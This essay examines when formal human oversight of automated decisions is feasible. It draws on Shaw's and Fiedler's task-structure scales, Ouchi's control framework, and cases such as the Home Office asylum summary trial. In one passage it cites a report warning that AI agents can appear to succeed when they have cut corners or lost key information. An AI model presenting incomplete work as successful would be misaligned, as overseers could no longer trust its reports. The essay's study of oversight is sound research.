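# Task verifiability and the feasibility of formal human oversight of automated decisions

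## What formal oversight is and when it is feasible

In formal oversight of automated decisions, a rule assigns named people to monitor a system's decisions and intervene when one is wrong. The rule sets out their duty, authority and procedure. Governments and companies rely on this kind of oversight in fields such as welfare, hiring and medical diagnosis, often assuming that a competent person with the file in front of them will notice a bad decision. That assumption is safer for some tasks than others, as two jobs in public administration show.

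An official who knows a claimant's income and household can check a computed benefit payment by recalculating it, because the rules fix the amount and so provide a standard for comparison. Authorities trust such standards enough to attach money to them. American states face financial penalties when their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). In Britain the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, estimates that 21 per cent of reviews of Universal Credit claims find a payment error, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports. That figure would be hard to produce if reviewers had no agreed idea of an error. However, recalculating a payment cannot reveal that the income figure behind it is false.

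An official who approves a machine-written summary of a long case file cannot tell from the summary alone what it leaves out. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has trialled a tool that summarises asylum interviews, and described the trial in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The tool uses the language model GPT-4o to write new text, so it can leave out facts that matter to the decision, as Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing. There is no single correct summary to compare the output with, so the official has to reread the transcript to find an omission. According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, the trial summaries lacked references to the transcript, and the tool saved an average of 23 minutes a case. An official who reread the transcript would presumably lose most of that saving.

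Technical specialists were able to find such errors. They checked every summary before the caseworkers in the trial used it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, according to an official answer published under the title *Asylum* on Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records. Among users of the remaining summaries, 23 per cent were still not fully confident in them. EIN also reports that the Home Office found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, but specialists had already screened the summaries used in those cases. In April 2026, when the tool went into general use, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that its design follows the "human in the loop" principle and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament. He did not say whether the person in the loop could notice a fact missing from a summary.

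### Oversight, control and accountability

Formal oversight differs from much other supervision in that someone has a duty to carry it out. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, Motahhare Eslami described "everyday oversight", in which users investigate and publicise the failures of algorithms on their own initiative. In her talk, summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, she credited these users with finding harms that formal audits miss. But they have no duty to do this, and no one can rely on them to check a given decision.

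Control directly constrains what a system does, for example by capping payments or forbidding certain actions. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe control as applied before or during operation to prevent failures. They describe oversight as either happening after the event or belonging to policy and governance. It detects failures, corrects them or creates incentives to avoid future ones. An overseer who wants to stop a failure before it does harm also needs control, because detecting the failure doesn't prevent the harm unless someone can then apply a control.

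Manheim and Homewood build on research into company boards. For *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight*, Cullen and Brennan (2017) interviewed 25 directors of investment funds and ran a focus group to learn what fund boards do in practice. The firm that creates and markets a fund also picks its directors and, in effect, its service providers, and the fund typically has no employees for the board to observe. Cullen and Brennan classified the possible roles by whether a party observes directly and whether it can act directly. Control combines direct observation with direct action, monitoring is direct observation alone, and shareholders who withdraw their money act directly but observe indirectly. Oversight is weaker than control or monitoring because the board observes indirectly and can act only through others. Regulators and investors who expect a fund board to exercise control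 therefore expect more than it can do. Cullen and Brennan acknowledge that their categories are ideal types and that real boards don't fit them neatly.

A lack of power held the fund boards back, regardless of how difficult their decisions were. Any theory that explains oversight failures by the nature of the task must account for cases like this.

In law and company rules, "human oversight" usually includes a power to override or stop the system, so it overlaps both sides of Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control. They accept that a factory line with a human inspector can be described either as an automated process with an overseer outside it or as a single system with a human control inside it. They treat the choice between these descriptions as a management decision, provided the organisation states clearly what the supervision is for and how it achieves that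 purpose.

Accountability is also distinct from oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the word to mean an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. An inquiry can hold an official accountable for a decision that nobody could have checked in time, and an overseer can catch an error without anyone being held accountable for it. The obligation also changes how overseers behave, sometimes for the worse. An overseer who must file a report after every override, and who doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let the output stand.

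### The aims of oversight and what an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework that also came out of the Dagstuhl seminar. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

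On this account, oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is error detection, where the person notices inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. The third is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

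Error detection and synergy can differ widely, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 9 of every 100 summaries are faulty, as in the asylum trial, and an overseer catches two thirds of the faulty ones (the detection rate) but wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones (the false rejection rate). The overseer then rejects six faulty summaries and about nine good ones, and misses three faulty ones. In general, if *e* is the share of faulty decisions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate, the overseer misses faulty decisions making up a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all decisions and rejects sound ones making up a share (1 − *e*)*f*. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless, because every sound decision is rejected too.

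Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as picking signals out of noise. The overseer must have access to the relevant cues, notice them, and interpret them correctly. Intervention then requires a person able to act and an action that is feasible at that moment. A summary with references to the transcript would make cues more available. Interpretation is harder to support. One aid they list is clear standards for what counts as a problem, which the benefit rules provide and the asylum file mostly does not. They also distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight checks single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and can lead to a redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A caseworker who sees one summary at a time may never learn how often the summaries are wrong, but a team that compares a few hundred of them with their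 transcripts would.

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions that an overseer must meet. Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, gives the overseer no such power. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through. People lose it when they are badly short of sleep or when the work is so uneventful that they cannot keep their minds from wandering. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, because a racist overseer of university admissions could fully meet the other three conditions and still use the role to disadvantage applicants of colour.

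Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because different settings demand different amounts, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Being appointed as an overseer does not guarantee that a person meets any of these conditions. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU authority, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

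The two officials can both refuse to sign, and they may be equally rested and conscientious, but they differ in what they can know about the decision in front of them. The properties of a task mainly affect this knowledge. When the goal is clear, the overseer knows what to look for. If few paths lead to an acceptable solution, and few solutions are acceptable, the overseer can retrace the work or compare the answer with the acceptable ones. If the decision is verifiable, there is some way to show that it is right.

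The task can also affect the other conditions. Some processes, such as fuel injection in a car engine, run too fast for anyone to intervene, so the overseer lacks causal power as well. Dull tasks wear down self-control. A vague standard may even undermine the overseer's intentions, because it makes an override hard to defend. But the task affects oversight mainly through what the overseer can know. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen example factors that help or hinder oversight, of which fourteen bear on epistemic access and five on causal power. The list, which they do not present as complete, covers the system, the person and the surroundings. It does not include the structure of the task, though domain expertise and time pressure come close, so either the task matters only through the listed factors or the list is missing one.

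### Oversight on paper, feasible oversight and effective oversight

Oversight exists formally when a rule specifies the overseer, the duty and the procedure. It is feasible when a suitable person, with the time, information and authority the organisation actually provides, could tell bad decisions from good ones and act on that judgement. It is effective when the person appointed does this often enough to reduce harm.

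At a hearing in July 2026, an official from the US Department of Veterans Affairs assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, as FedScoop reports in *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The same article mentions an inspector general's finding that 8,000 automated decisions or letters in the department's pension and fiduciary service omitted favourable findings and had incomplete evidence summaries. This finding does not contradict the official, because it concerns a different service. However, his assurance covered who decides claims but not how long the employee has for each one. A member of the committee complained at the hearing about cuts in the number of claims examiners and penalties for staff who miss production targets.

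*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening the control itself. It proposes testing reviewers' power directly, with minimum time budgets for review, access to the primary evidence and measurable routes for an override. Manheim and Homewood likewise place the burden of proof on the organisation, which must explain why having a human in the loop is sufficient for the risk in question. Gaube and colleagues add that ineffective oversight can itself cause harm, because it creates an illusion of control and can make the overseer a scapegoat for the designer's mistakes.

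Feasible oversight can also fail. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that direct answers from an AI system were associated with greater reliance on it over time, and that people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it, and it can cause oversight to fail even when the task is well structured.

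### The argument from task structure

The claim that the task decides whether formal oversight is feasible rests on the following argument.

1. Formal oversight works only if the overseer can tell acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones in time and at a bearable cost.
2. This ability depends on four properties of the task: how clear its goal is, how many paths lead to a solution, how specific the acceptable solution is, and how far anyone can verify the decision.
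3. Much AI output comes from tasks with unclear goals, many paths, many acceptable solutions and decisions that are hard to verify.
4. Therefore, to require a reviewer for such output often yields oversight in form only.

Each premise can be disputed, and so can the step to (4), which requires the dependence in (2) to be strong. If training, time or better tools can make up for a badly structured task, the reviewer may do good work even if (1), (2) and (3) are all true.

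Manheim and Homewood would accept most of (1), since they regard the ability to detect failures as essential to all oversight. The words "in time" are more doubtful. Banks detect some fraud only after it has happened and then reverse the transaction. Even when an accident cannot be undone, a report on it may give managers a reason to prevent the next one. Oversight also does not always require judging individual decisions. Unfair treatment of a group may show up only across many cases, each of which looks acceptable by itself.

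One of Manheim and Homewood's examples is a problem for (2). They argue that a person watching in real time cannot meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to the code of a complex system, because even the developers often do not understand the effects of those changes. Yet automated tests, or in some cases a formal proof, can check the same changes. If that is right, verifiability depends on both the task and the available means of checking, and an organisation can sometimes change how verifiable a task is.

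The evidence for (3) is clearest for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) traces their failures to two steps, turning a goal into a plan and turning the plan into action, and warns that an agent can seem to succeed when it has cut corners or lost track of key information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and holds that human approval of each action in a long task is impossible by construction. But this second point is more about volume and pace than task structure, because there can be too many actions for anyone to review even when each is easy to check. And many automated outputs, including the benefit payment, have a definite right answer.

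The conclusion, (4), is also a factual claim that researchers can test without settling the premises. *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (2024), an editorial on AI in the life sciences, accepts that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts but maintains that well-chosen interventions can still preserve accountability and safety. The asylum trial offers limited support for this view, since the specialists found faults in 9 per cent of the summaries even though the task was poorly structured. Nobody has published how many they missed, or what their hours would cost across the whole caseload.

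## Four properties of a task and how they are measured

The four properties in premise (2) come from psychological research on small groups. Experimenters gave groups different tasks and sometimes got conflicting results, but they had few ways to describe how the tasks differed. Marvin Shaw (1963), in *Scaling Group Tasks*, proposed a way to measure these differences, and the psychologist Fred Fiedler used some of the resulting scales to define task structure. Both men were interested in how groups carry out a task. Using the scales to predict whether an overseer can check the result is a new application.

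### How Shaw scaled the tasks

Shaw, of the University of Florida, gathered 104 tasks from published experiments, other researchers and parlour games. He drafted a list of attributes that might distinguish tasks, asked experienced social psychologists to comment on it, and kept the ten that half of them agreed on. Four of these were goal clarity, path multiplicity, solution multiplicity and the verifiability of the decision. The other six were difficulty, the need for members to coordinate, the balance of mental and physical work, the number of skills involved, how interesting the task is, and how familiar it is to the population.

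Forty-nine judges, all but two of them graduate students in psychology, then rated every task on every attribute. Shaw adapted the method of equal-appearing intervals, which Thurstone and Chave had published in 1929 for measuring attitudes. Each judge read the definition of one attribute, sorted the tasks into four piles from highest to lowest, and divided each pile in two. The eight piles could differ in size, but the steps between them were supposed to look equal to the judge, so that each pile's position could serve as a number. Shaw took the median of a task's 49 placements as its scale value on that attribute.

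His values fit a scale from 0 to 8 on which each pile covers one point. For example, if 44 of the 49 judges put a task in the lowest pile, the median falls 24.5/44 of the way through that pile, at 0.56. Several arithmetic puzzles have this value for solution multiplicity. One of them asks how much money a woman had before a day's shopping, and the answer is $45. This puzzle also scores 7.39 for verifiability, 6.25 for goal clarity and 1.77 for path multiplicity.

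The judges agreed far more about some attributes than others. Shaw counted a task as consistently placed if the middle half of its ratings fell within three points of each other. By this test, the judges placed at least 90 of the 104 tasks consistently for solution multiplicity, 81 for path multiplicity and 80 for verifiability, but only 34 for goal clarity, the fewest for any of the ten attributes. In one logic puzzle, the group must work out the name of a train's engineer from a list of clues. Most judges put it in the lowest pile for solution multiplicity, yet the middle half of their ratings for goal clarity spanned 4.1 points.

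The definition of goal clarity may be partly at fault. Shaw noticed that judges were most consistent when rating the attributes with the most detailed definitions, and he had defined goal clarity in a single sentence. He had also told the judges to assume that every group member understood the instructions, which left them little basis for rating how clear a task was.

Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. Shaw could compare ratings with behaviour only for difficulty, where the ratings of six arithmetic problems correlated at 0.79 with the errors real groups made. He offered Fiedler's use of four of the other attributes as evidence that they help make sense of how groups perform. The study doesn't show that people catch more wrong answers in tasks the judges rated as verifiable.

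### Fiedler's measure of task structure

In Fiedler's contingency model, which kind of leader suits a group depends on how favourable the situation is to the leader. Fishbein, Landy and Hatch, in *A Consideration of Two Assumptions Underlying Fiedler's Contingency Model*, list three dimensions of that situation: the leader's relations with the members, the power of the leader's position and the structure of the task. To measure task structure, Fiedler took goal clarity, path multiplicity, solution multiplicity and verifiability from Shaw's list. Three judges rated 35 tasks on all four properties, and Shaw reports reliabilities from 0.80 to 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So a few judges can apply the scales consistently, at least to some sets of tasks.

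A clear goal and a verifiable decision make a task more structured, whereas many paths and many solutions make it less so. Combining the four ratings therefore requires reversing the two multiplicity scales, so that a value of 1 on the eight-point scale becomes 7. Reversed solution multiplicity is called solution specificity.

*The Effect of Cultural Heterogeneity, Leader Power, and Leader Attitudes* (Fiedler, 1965) reports an experiment in which three-man teams in the Belgian navy did both structured and unstructured tasks. The structured task was to find the shortest route for a ship that had a given fuel capacity and had to call at ten ports and sail certain legs. The unstructured task was to write a letter of up to 250 words urging boys of sixteen and seventeen to enlist. Fiedler would have preferred a less structured task, such as inventing a fable, but officers at the training centre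 warned that the men might resist it.

Fiedler's own descriptions of structure stress clarity. He writes that the goal and procedure of a structured task are apparent to the men and that the leader can spell them out. *Leadership Style and the Performance of Co-acting Groups* (Fiedler, 1966) likewise contrasts structured, clearly stated tasks with vague, ambiguous ones. He also cites a supermarket study in which company officials rated staff jobs as highly structured. Neither description of structure mentions whether anyone can show that a result is right.

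That omission matters even for the navy tasks. A team could easily check that its route stayed within the fuel limit, but to prove that it was the shortest, the team would have had to rule out the alternatives. A ship can call at ten ports in more than 3.6 million orders, before fuel and compulsory legs exclude some of them. An experimenter who already had the answer could mark the route at a glance. A panel can evidently agree about the quality of work even when it has no correct answer, as with the recruiting letters. Seven Dutch-speaking judges rated the letters for qualities such as style, persuasiveness and originality with an estimated reliability of 0.92.

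### Telling the properties apart

Goal clarity is the degree to which a task's requirements are clearly stated and known to the people who do it and the people who check it. Shaw's definition mentions only the people doing the task, but an overseer who does not know the requirements has nothing to compare the result with. An order to "improve morale" scores low because two managers could carry it out in good faith and disagree about whether either had succeeded. If the company defined morale as the average score in a staff survey, the goal would be clear, but it might no longer be the goal the company cared about, since a manager can raise the score by pressing staff for kind answers.

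A task with a clear goal can still have many good answers. The navy recruits knew who their letter was for, what it should achieve and how long it could be, but they could still have written countless good letters. Clarity is about how the requirements are stated, so it differs from solution specificity, which is about how few results would meet them.

Path multiplicity is the number of different procedures that lead to an acceptable solution. Mathematicians have proved Pythagoras's theorem in hundreds of ways, so proving it is a task with very high path multiplicity. A reader can check any one of the proofs by confirming that each step follows from the ones before, regardless of how the author found it or how many others exist. High path multiplicity is a problem mainly when an overseer has no test for the result and has to judge the work by whether it followed the expected procedure.

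The same example shows that specificity depends on what counts as the solution. There is only one acceptable answer if the task is to say whether the theorem is true, but there are hundreds if the task is to produce a proof. Anyone who rates a task therefore has to define its output first, and for automated decisions the output is whatever the overseer has to approve.

Solution specificity is how few acceptable solutions there are. In the eight queens puzzle, the player must place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. There are 92 solutions, and anyone who knows how a queen moves can check a proposed one in a minute by looking along the rows, columns and diagonals. The overseer needs a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, and such a rule can work even when there are several good answers. There is no comparable rule for the asylum summaries.

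Verifiability is how far anyone can show that a decision is correct. Shaw allows three ways of showing this: by logic, as in mathematics, by appeal to an authority, such as a census, or by looking at the consequences. Logic or an authority can settle a question before anyone acts on the decision, but the consequences can be seen only afterwards. For example, a forecast that it will rain tomorrow has one right answer, which everyone will know by tomorrow evening. Someone who studies the forecast a week later may therefore consider it verifiable, even though an overseer who had to approve it today could not have checked it that way.

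Forecasts expressed as probabilities are even harder to verify. If a system gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and it rains, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. A reviewer with a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 30 per cent of the time, so the decisions may be verifiable as a set even when none is verifiable alone.

### Are there really four properties?

Shaw doubted that all his attributes were independent and tested them with factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a smaller number of dimensions behind a set of correlated ratings. Solution multiplicity, path multiplicity and verifiability turned out to be almost the same measure. The correlations among the three were all about 0.9 in size, with verifiability falling as the other two rose. Goal clarity correlated with these three at only 0.2 to 0.3 in size. It was more closely tied to difficulty,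 since the judges tended to see easier tasks as clearer.

A second analysis excluded goal clarity, because its ratings were so unreliable, and 34 tasks that the judges had sorted inconsistently. It again placed the other three attributes on one factor. Shaw used both analyses and some theoretical considerations to reduce his ten attributes to six dimensions: difficulty, solution multiplicity, cooperation requirements, the balance of mental and physical work, familiarity and intrinsic interest. He dropped goal clarity and treated path multiplicity and verifiability as probable consequences of solution multiplicity. He reasoned that if a task has many acceptable solutions, there will almost necessarily be several ways to reach them, and it is very unlikely that anyone can demonstrate that one of the solutions is correct.

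On this evidence, a measure that combines the four attributes counts one property three times and adds a second, poorly measured one. A rough calculation from Shaw's correlations and standard deviations shows that goal clarity would account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in a plain average of the four ratings over his 104 tasks. The average would correlate at about 0.95 with each of the other three ratings and at about 0.4 with goal clarity. It would therefore mostly measure how many solutions a task has, although Fiedler described structure mainly in terms of clarity.

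The properties don't always go together. The eight queens puzzle has many solutions, but each is easy to verify, so Shaw's reasoning describes a tendency at most. The strength of that tendency depends on the sample of tasks. Many of Shaw's tasks were arithmetic and logic puzzles with a single answer that anyone could show to be correct, and he names human-relations problems and matters of opinion as tasks with almost unlimited solutions. A sample made up mostly of these two kinds would produce high correlations between the properties even if other kinds of work didn't fit the pattern.

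*The Task Space*, a recent paper that places laboratory tasks along 24 dimensions, addresses this worry by keeping similar dimensions separate. It argues that researchers should merge dimensions only after trying them on practical questions, not because they correlate in an arbitrary set of existing tasks. It compares the problem with personality research, where Hough objected in 1992 to combining sociability and energy into one trait of extroversion because only energy predicted success at work. Similarly, if verifiability predicts whether an overseer catches errors and path multiplicity does not, a combined score will obscure the difference.

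Goal clarity may be less independent of the other attributes than its weak correlations suggest, because unreliable ratings correlate poorly with everything. It also varied less than any other attribute, probably because experimenters write instructions that their subjects can follow. Public officials often work from less careful instructions, so Shaw's data may understate how much unclear goals matter in the work that formal oversight covers.

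### Four tasks scored

The table applies the four scales to tasks that an organisation might automate. The scores are illustrations rather than measurements, since no panel of judges produced them. Each task is scored on Shaw's range of 0 to 8, from the viewpoint of an overseer who must approve the output before anyone acts on it. The average uses the reversed score for path multiplicity, so a higher average means more structure.

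| Task | Goal clarity | Path multiplicity | Solution specificity | Verifiability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a statutory benefit | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Predicting whether a defendant will return to court | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4.75 |
| Changing the code of a payment system | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Summarising a case file | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |

The benefit computation resembles the shopping puzzle, whose average, calculated the same way, is 6.8. Goal clarity for the benefit computation is 6 because the statute specifies what to pay, although terms such as "household" can be disputed. Path multiplicity is 1 because the rules prescribe nearly every step. Only one amount is correct once the facts are settled, but specificity is only 7 because some rules leave an official a little discretion. Verifiability is 7 because the overseer can repeat the calculation but cannot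 confirm the income figure by doing so.

The court prediction has a very clear goal, with a score of 7, because the hearing has a date and only cases such as late arrivals need a further rule. Path multiplicity is 5 because a judge's experience, a checklist and a statistical model are all reasonable ways to reach a prediction, though they may use many of the same facts. Specificity is 7 because the defendant will either appear or not, although several similar figures could be defensible if a system gives a probability. Verifiability is only 2 because nobody can show at the time of the decision that the prediction is right. The court's records may settle it later if the defendant goes free, but if the court detains the defendant because of the prediction, no one will ever find out whether it was right.

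Suppose a programmer or an AI system has to change the payment system so that it doesn't pay the same claim twice. The purpose is plain, but goal clarity is 5 because the change must also leave everything else working, and few organisations have written down everything their software is supposed to do. Path multiplicity is 7 because programmers could make the change in many ways. Specificity is 2 because many versions of the code would be acceptable, provided they fit the existing system and make the right payments. Verifiability is 6 because the overseer can run the new code on claims whose correct outcome is already known, though this will miss errors in situations nobody thought to test. If the overseer had to judge the change by reading it, as Manheim and Homewood warn, a score of 2 or 3 would be more realistic.

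The summary scores 3 for goal clarity because an instruction to include whatever matters to the case leaves the official to decide what matters. Path multiplicity is 6 because the writer can organise the material by date, by issue or by witness, and can work through the file in any order. Specificity is 1 because many different summaries could serve a caseworker well. Verifiability is 3 because an overseer can trace each statement to the file, but has to reread the file to find omissions and then decide whether they matter.

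The court prediction has a much higher average score than the code change, but an overseer with a good set of tests can do much more about bad code than about a bad prediction. The prediction would still rank higher if all four scores of either task moved by one point. It scores well because its goal is clear and its answer is specific, but neither helps the overseer know what the defendant will do.

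These two tasks also do not fit the pattern in Shaw's data. A straight line fitted to his ratings, predicting verifiability from the number of solutions alone, would give the code change a verifiability of about 3 and the court prediction about 7, almost the opposite of the scores in the table. Predictions about people and changes to software are both commonly automated, so an organisation that judged its tasks by the number of acceptable answers could easily assign its overseers to the wrong tasks.

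### Ill-structured problems and task complexity

Psychologists and computer scientists developed a similar idea to study problem-solving. Kim and Soergel (2005), in *Task classification scheme*, trace the distinction between well-defined and ill-defined problems to the psychologist Walter Reitman. The distinction applies to a problem's starting point as well as its goal. Fiedler's measure of task structure has no separate scale for the starting point, yet an official may know exactly what a decision requires and still be unable to check it because half the documents are missing.

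Herbert Simon, who worked on both human and machine problem-solving, later defined a well-structured problem as one with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical procedure for applying it. The eight queens puzzle meets both conditions even though it has 92 solutions, but the recruiting letter does not. Simon also denied that there is a sharp line between well-structured and ill-structured problems, because a problem's classification depends on the knowledge and computing power available. A payment system is then a better-structured problem with a set of tests than without one. This supports the objection that a task's verifiability depends on the means of checking it.

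Kim and Soergel also distinguish the clarity of a path from the number of paths. For example, a combination lock has one solution, which anyone can easily check by pulling the handle, but a person who has forgotten the number has to go through the laborious process of trying one combination after another.

Campbell's 1988 account of task complexity covers what makes a task demanding for the person doing it. Kim and Soergel draw several features from it, including multiple simultaneous goals, multiple possible paths, conflicting subtasks, and uncertainty about whether a path will lead to the goal. Campbell sorts complex tasks into decision, judgement, problem and fuzzy tasks. Complexity overlaps with low structure because both include multiple paths. But the difficulty of doing a task can differ from the difficulty of verifying it. Programmers may need a month to make a complex change to a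 payment system that the overseer can test in an afternoon, while a model predicts a court appearance in a fraction of a second and leaves the overseer with nothing to test. Campbell's most useful addition for oversight is uncertainty about results, which explains why the prediction is hard to verify even though the question is simple.

The 24 dimensions of *The Task Space* come largely from earlier frameworks, including Shaw's. An online panel of 121 people rated 102 tasks on 23 of them, mostly by answering yes-or-no questions. The researchers themselves coded the remaining dimension, whether group members pursue different interests. The dimensions include the number of best solutions, the number of methods, and whether an expert or third party can verify an acceptable solution. None of them measures goal clarity, and the paper covers only laboratory tasks, which typically have well-defined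 goals.

It divides verifiability more finely than Shaw did. It has separate questions on whether the problem contains enough information for a valid solution, whether other people would accept an answer without dispute once the solver explained it, and whether the answer is obvious as soon as someone proposes it. An overseer's work may depend on which of these is true. If a correct answer is obvious on sight, almost anyone can approve it. If an expert would need a week to verify it, the task is still verifiable, but a busy official won't be able to check the answer.

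To test the dimensions, the researchers had 1,231 people do 20 of the tasks, alone or in groups of three or six, with easy, medium and hard versions of each task. Groups performed between three times worse and 60 per cent better than the best of an equal number of people working alone. A model using all 24 dimensions predicted the groups' advantage on unfamiliar tasks better than models built on a traditional typology. On creative tasks, the advantage depended on whether the answers were objectively verifiable, an interaction that averaging creativity and verifiability would have hidden. The experiment did not measure how well people catch errors in other people's work, so it only indirectly supports using task properties to predict successful oversight.

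*The Task Space* also distinguishes a class of task from its instances. Assigning students to rooms is a class. One instance might have three students and one constraint, while another has dozens of each. All 24 dimensions describe classes, and the researchers recorded complexity separately for each instance. A rule on formal oversight also usually applies to a class, such as all decisions on benefit claims, but the overseer receives individual claims. One claimant has a single salary and lives alone, while another is self-employed, earns a different amount each month and disputes who belongs to the household. The verifiability score of 7 in the table fits the first claim much better than the second.

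## What organisational research says about supervising different kinds of work

Shaw's scales describe tasks but don't address how to supervise them. Management researchers studied that question in the 1960s and 1970s, though for employees rather than machines. William Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) begins with the parts division of a large company. The division's purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Its warehouses needed about 1,400 people to store and ship the items.

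Ouchi attributed the difference to how each department could judge its work. A buyer asked several manufacturers for a price, so the supervisor mainly had to check that the buyer had kept costs down. A warehouse foreman had no such figure and had to watch the packers, compare what he saw with written rules and decide whether it was good enough. The example is weaker than it looks, because moving boxes takes more people than comparing quotes, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the staff in purchasing than in the warehouses. It still illustrates how a ready standard for comparison can reduce the work of supervision.

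### Two questions about the work

According to Ouchi, an organisation can monitor what its staff do or what results from it. Monitoring what they do is useful if managers understand how the work produces its result, and monitoring the result is useful if someone can measure it. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four combinations, each with its own form of control.

| | Managers understand the process | Managers don't understand the process |
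|---|---|---|
| **They can measure the result** | Control by behaviour or by output (Apollo moon programme) | Control by output (fashion boutique) |
| **They cannot measure the result** | Control by behaviour (tin-can plant) | Control by selection and shared values (research laboratory) |

Managers of a tin-can plant know exactly which steps turn metal into cans, so they can check that workers and machines follow those steps and know the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on leftover dresses. The Apollo engineers could specify every step of a moon landing and could also see whether the capsule came back. Because even one failure would have been unacceptable, hundreds of ground controllers monitored the steps.

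In a corporate research laboratory, managers don't know which behaviour leads to a discovery, and they may not know what a discovery is worth for ten to fifty years. Ouchi's answer, which he calls clan control, is to recruit people whose long training has given them the right values, and to reinforce those values through customs such as seminars and scientific publication. Clan control needs a stable membership, because people acquire values more slowly than skills.

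### How the two questions relate to the four properties

Understanding the process resembles low path multiplicity, because a supervisor who knows the one right procedure can check whether a worker follows it. But people can also understand a process that has many paths, such as proving Pythagoras's theorem. Measuring the result corresponds to verifiability and presupposes goal clarity, because nobody can measure success before deciding what counts as success. Solution specificity has no counterpart. The boutique's buyer could choose any of many good collections, and a supervisor could judge each by its sales.

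Ouchi's work fits formal oversight least well on timing. The boutique learns how well a buyer chose only when the dresses have sold or failed to sell, which is soon enough to retrain or replace the buyer but too late to stop a bad order. Ouchi was concerned with how people perform over many decisions, whereas formal oversight often requires someone to approve a single decision before it takes effect.

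By his scheme, a court that uses a system to predict whether defendants will return should control it by output. The court could compare a year's predictions with what the released defendants did, and stop using the system if the predictions were poor. That comparison doesn't help a judge decide whether to approve a single prediction, so the scheme suits systemic oversight better than real-time oversight. Summarising a case file falls into the same category as the work of a research laboratory, because it has neither a settled procedure nor an accepted measure of quality.

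### Exceptions and substitutes for supervision

The sociologist Charles Perrow had proposed a different pair of questions in 1967: how many exceptional cases a job involves, and whether people can analyse them by known methods or have to fall back on experience and intuition. Routine work has few exceptions and engineering has many, but both have known methods for analysing them. Craft work, which has few exceptions, and non-routine work, which has many, lack such methods.

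Perrow's idea of exceptions helps describe the differences between cases within one class of task, which the four properties don't capture. The benefit claimant with a single salary is an ordinary case, while the self-employed one is an exception, although an official may still be able to analyse it using the rules. Ouchi observes that an organisation can write a fairly small set of rules to cover 90 per cent of events and leave superiors to settle the rest. An agency could likewise automate the ordinary claims and send the exceptions to an official. However, this depends on recognising the exceptions, and a self-employed claimant wrongly listed in the file as salaried will look ordinary.

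Steven Kerr and John Jermier argued in 1978 that some features of a task, which they called substitutes for leadership, can make a supervisor unnecessary. If the work is routine and the worker can see at once whether it has gone well, the worker needs little guidance. The eCampusOntario textbook chapter *3.9 Substitutes for and Neutralizers of Leadership* explains that a substitute can clarify what people should do, motivate them or satisfy them, so that the leader doesn't have to. A neutraliser stops the leader from having any effect without replacing the leader. For example, a manager with no say over pay cannot use it to reward good work, and an overseer whose objections the organisation ignores is in much the same position.

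The structure that makes a task suitable for formal human oversight may also make the overseer redundant, because it allows substitutes for human checking. For example, an official can easily check a benefit calculation, but a second program could recalculate it, and the official might then add nothing.

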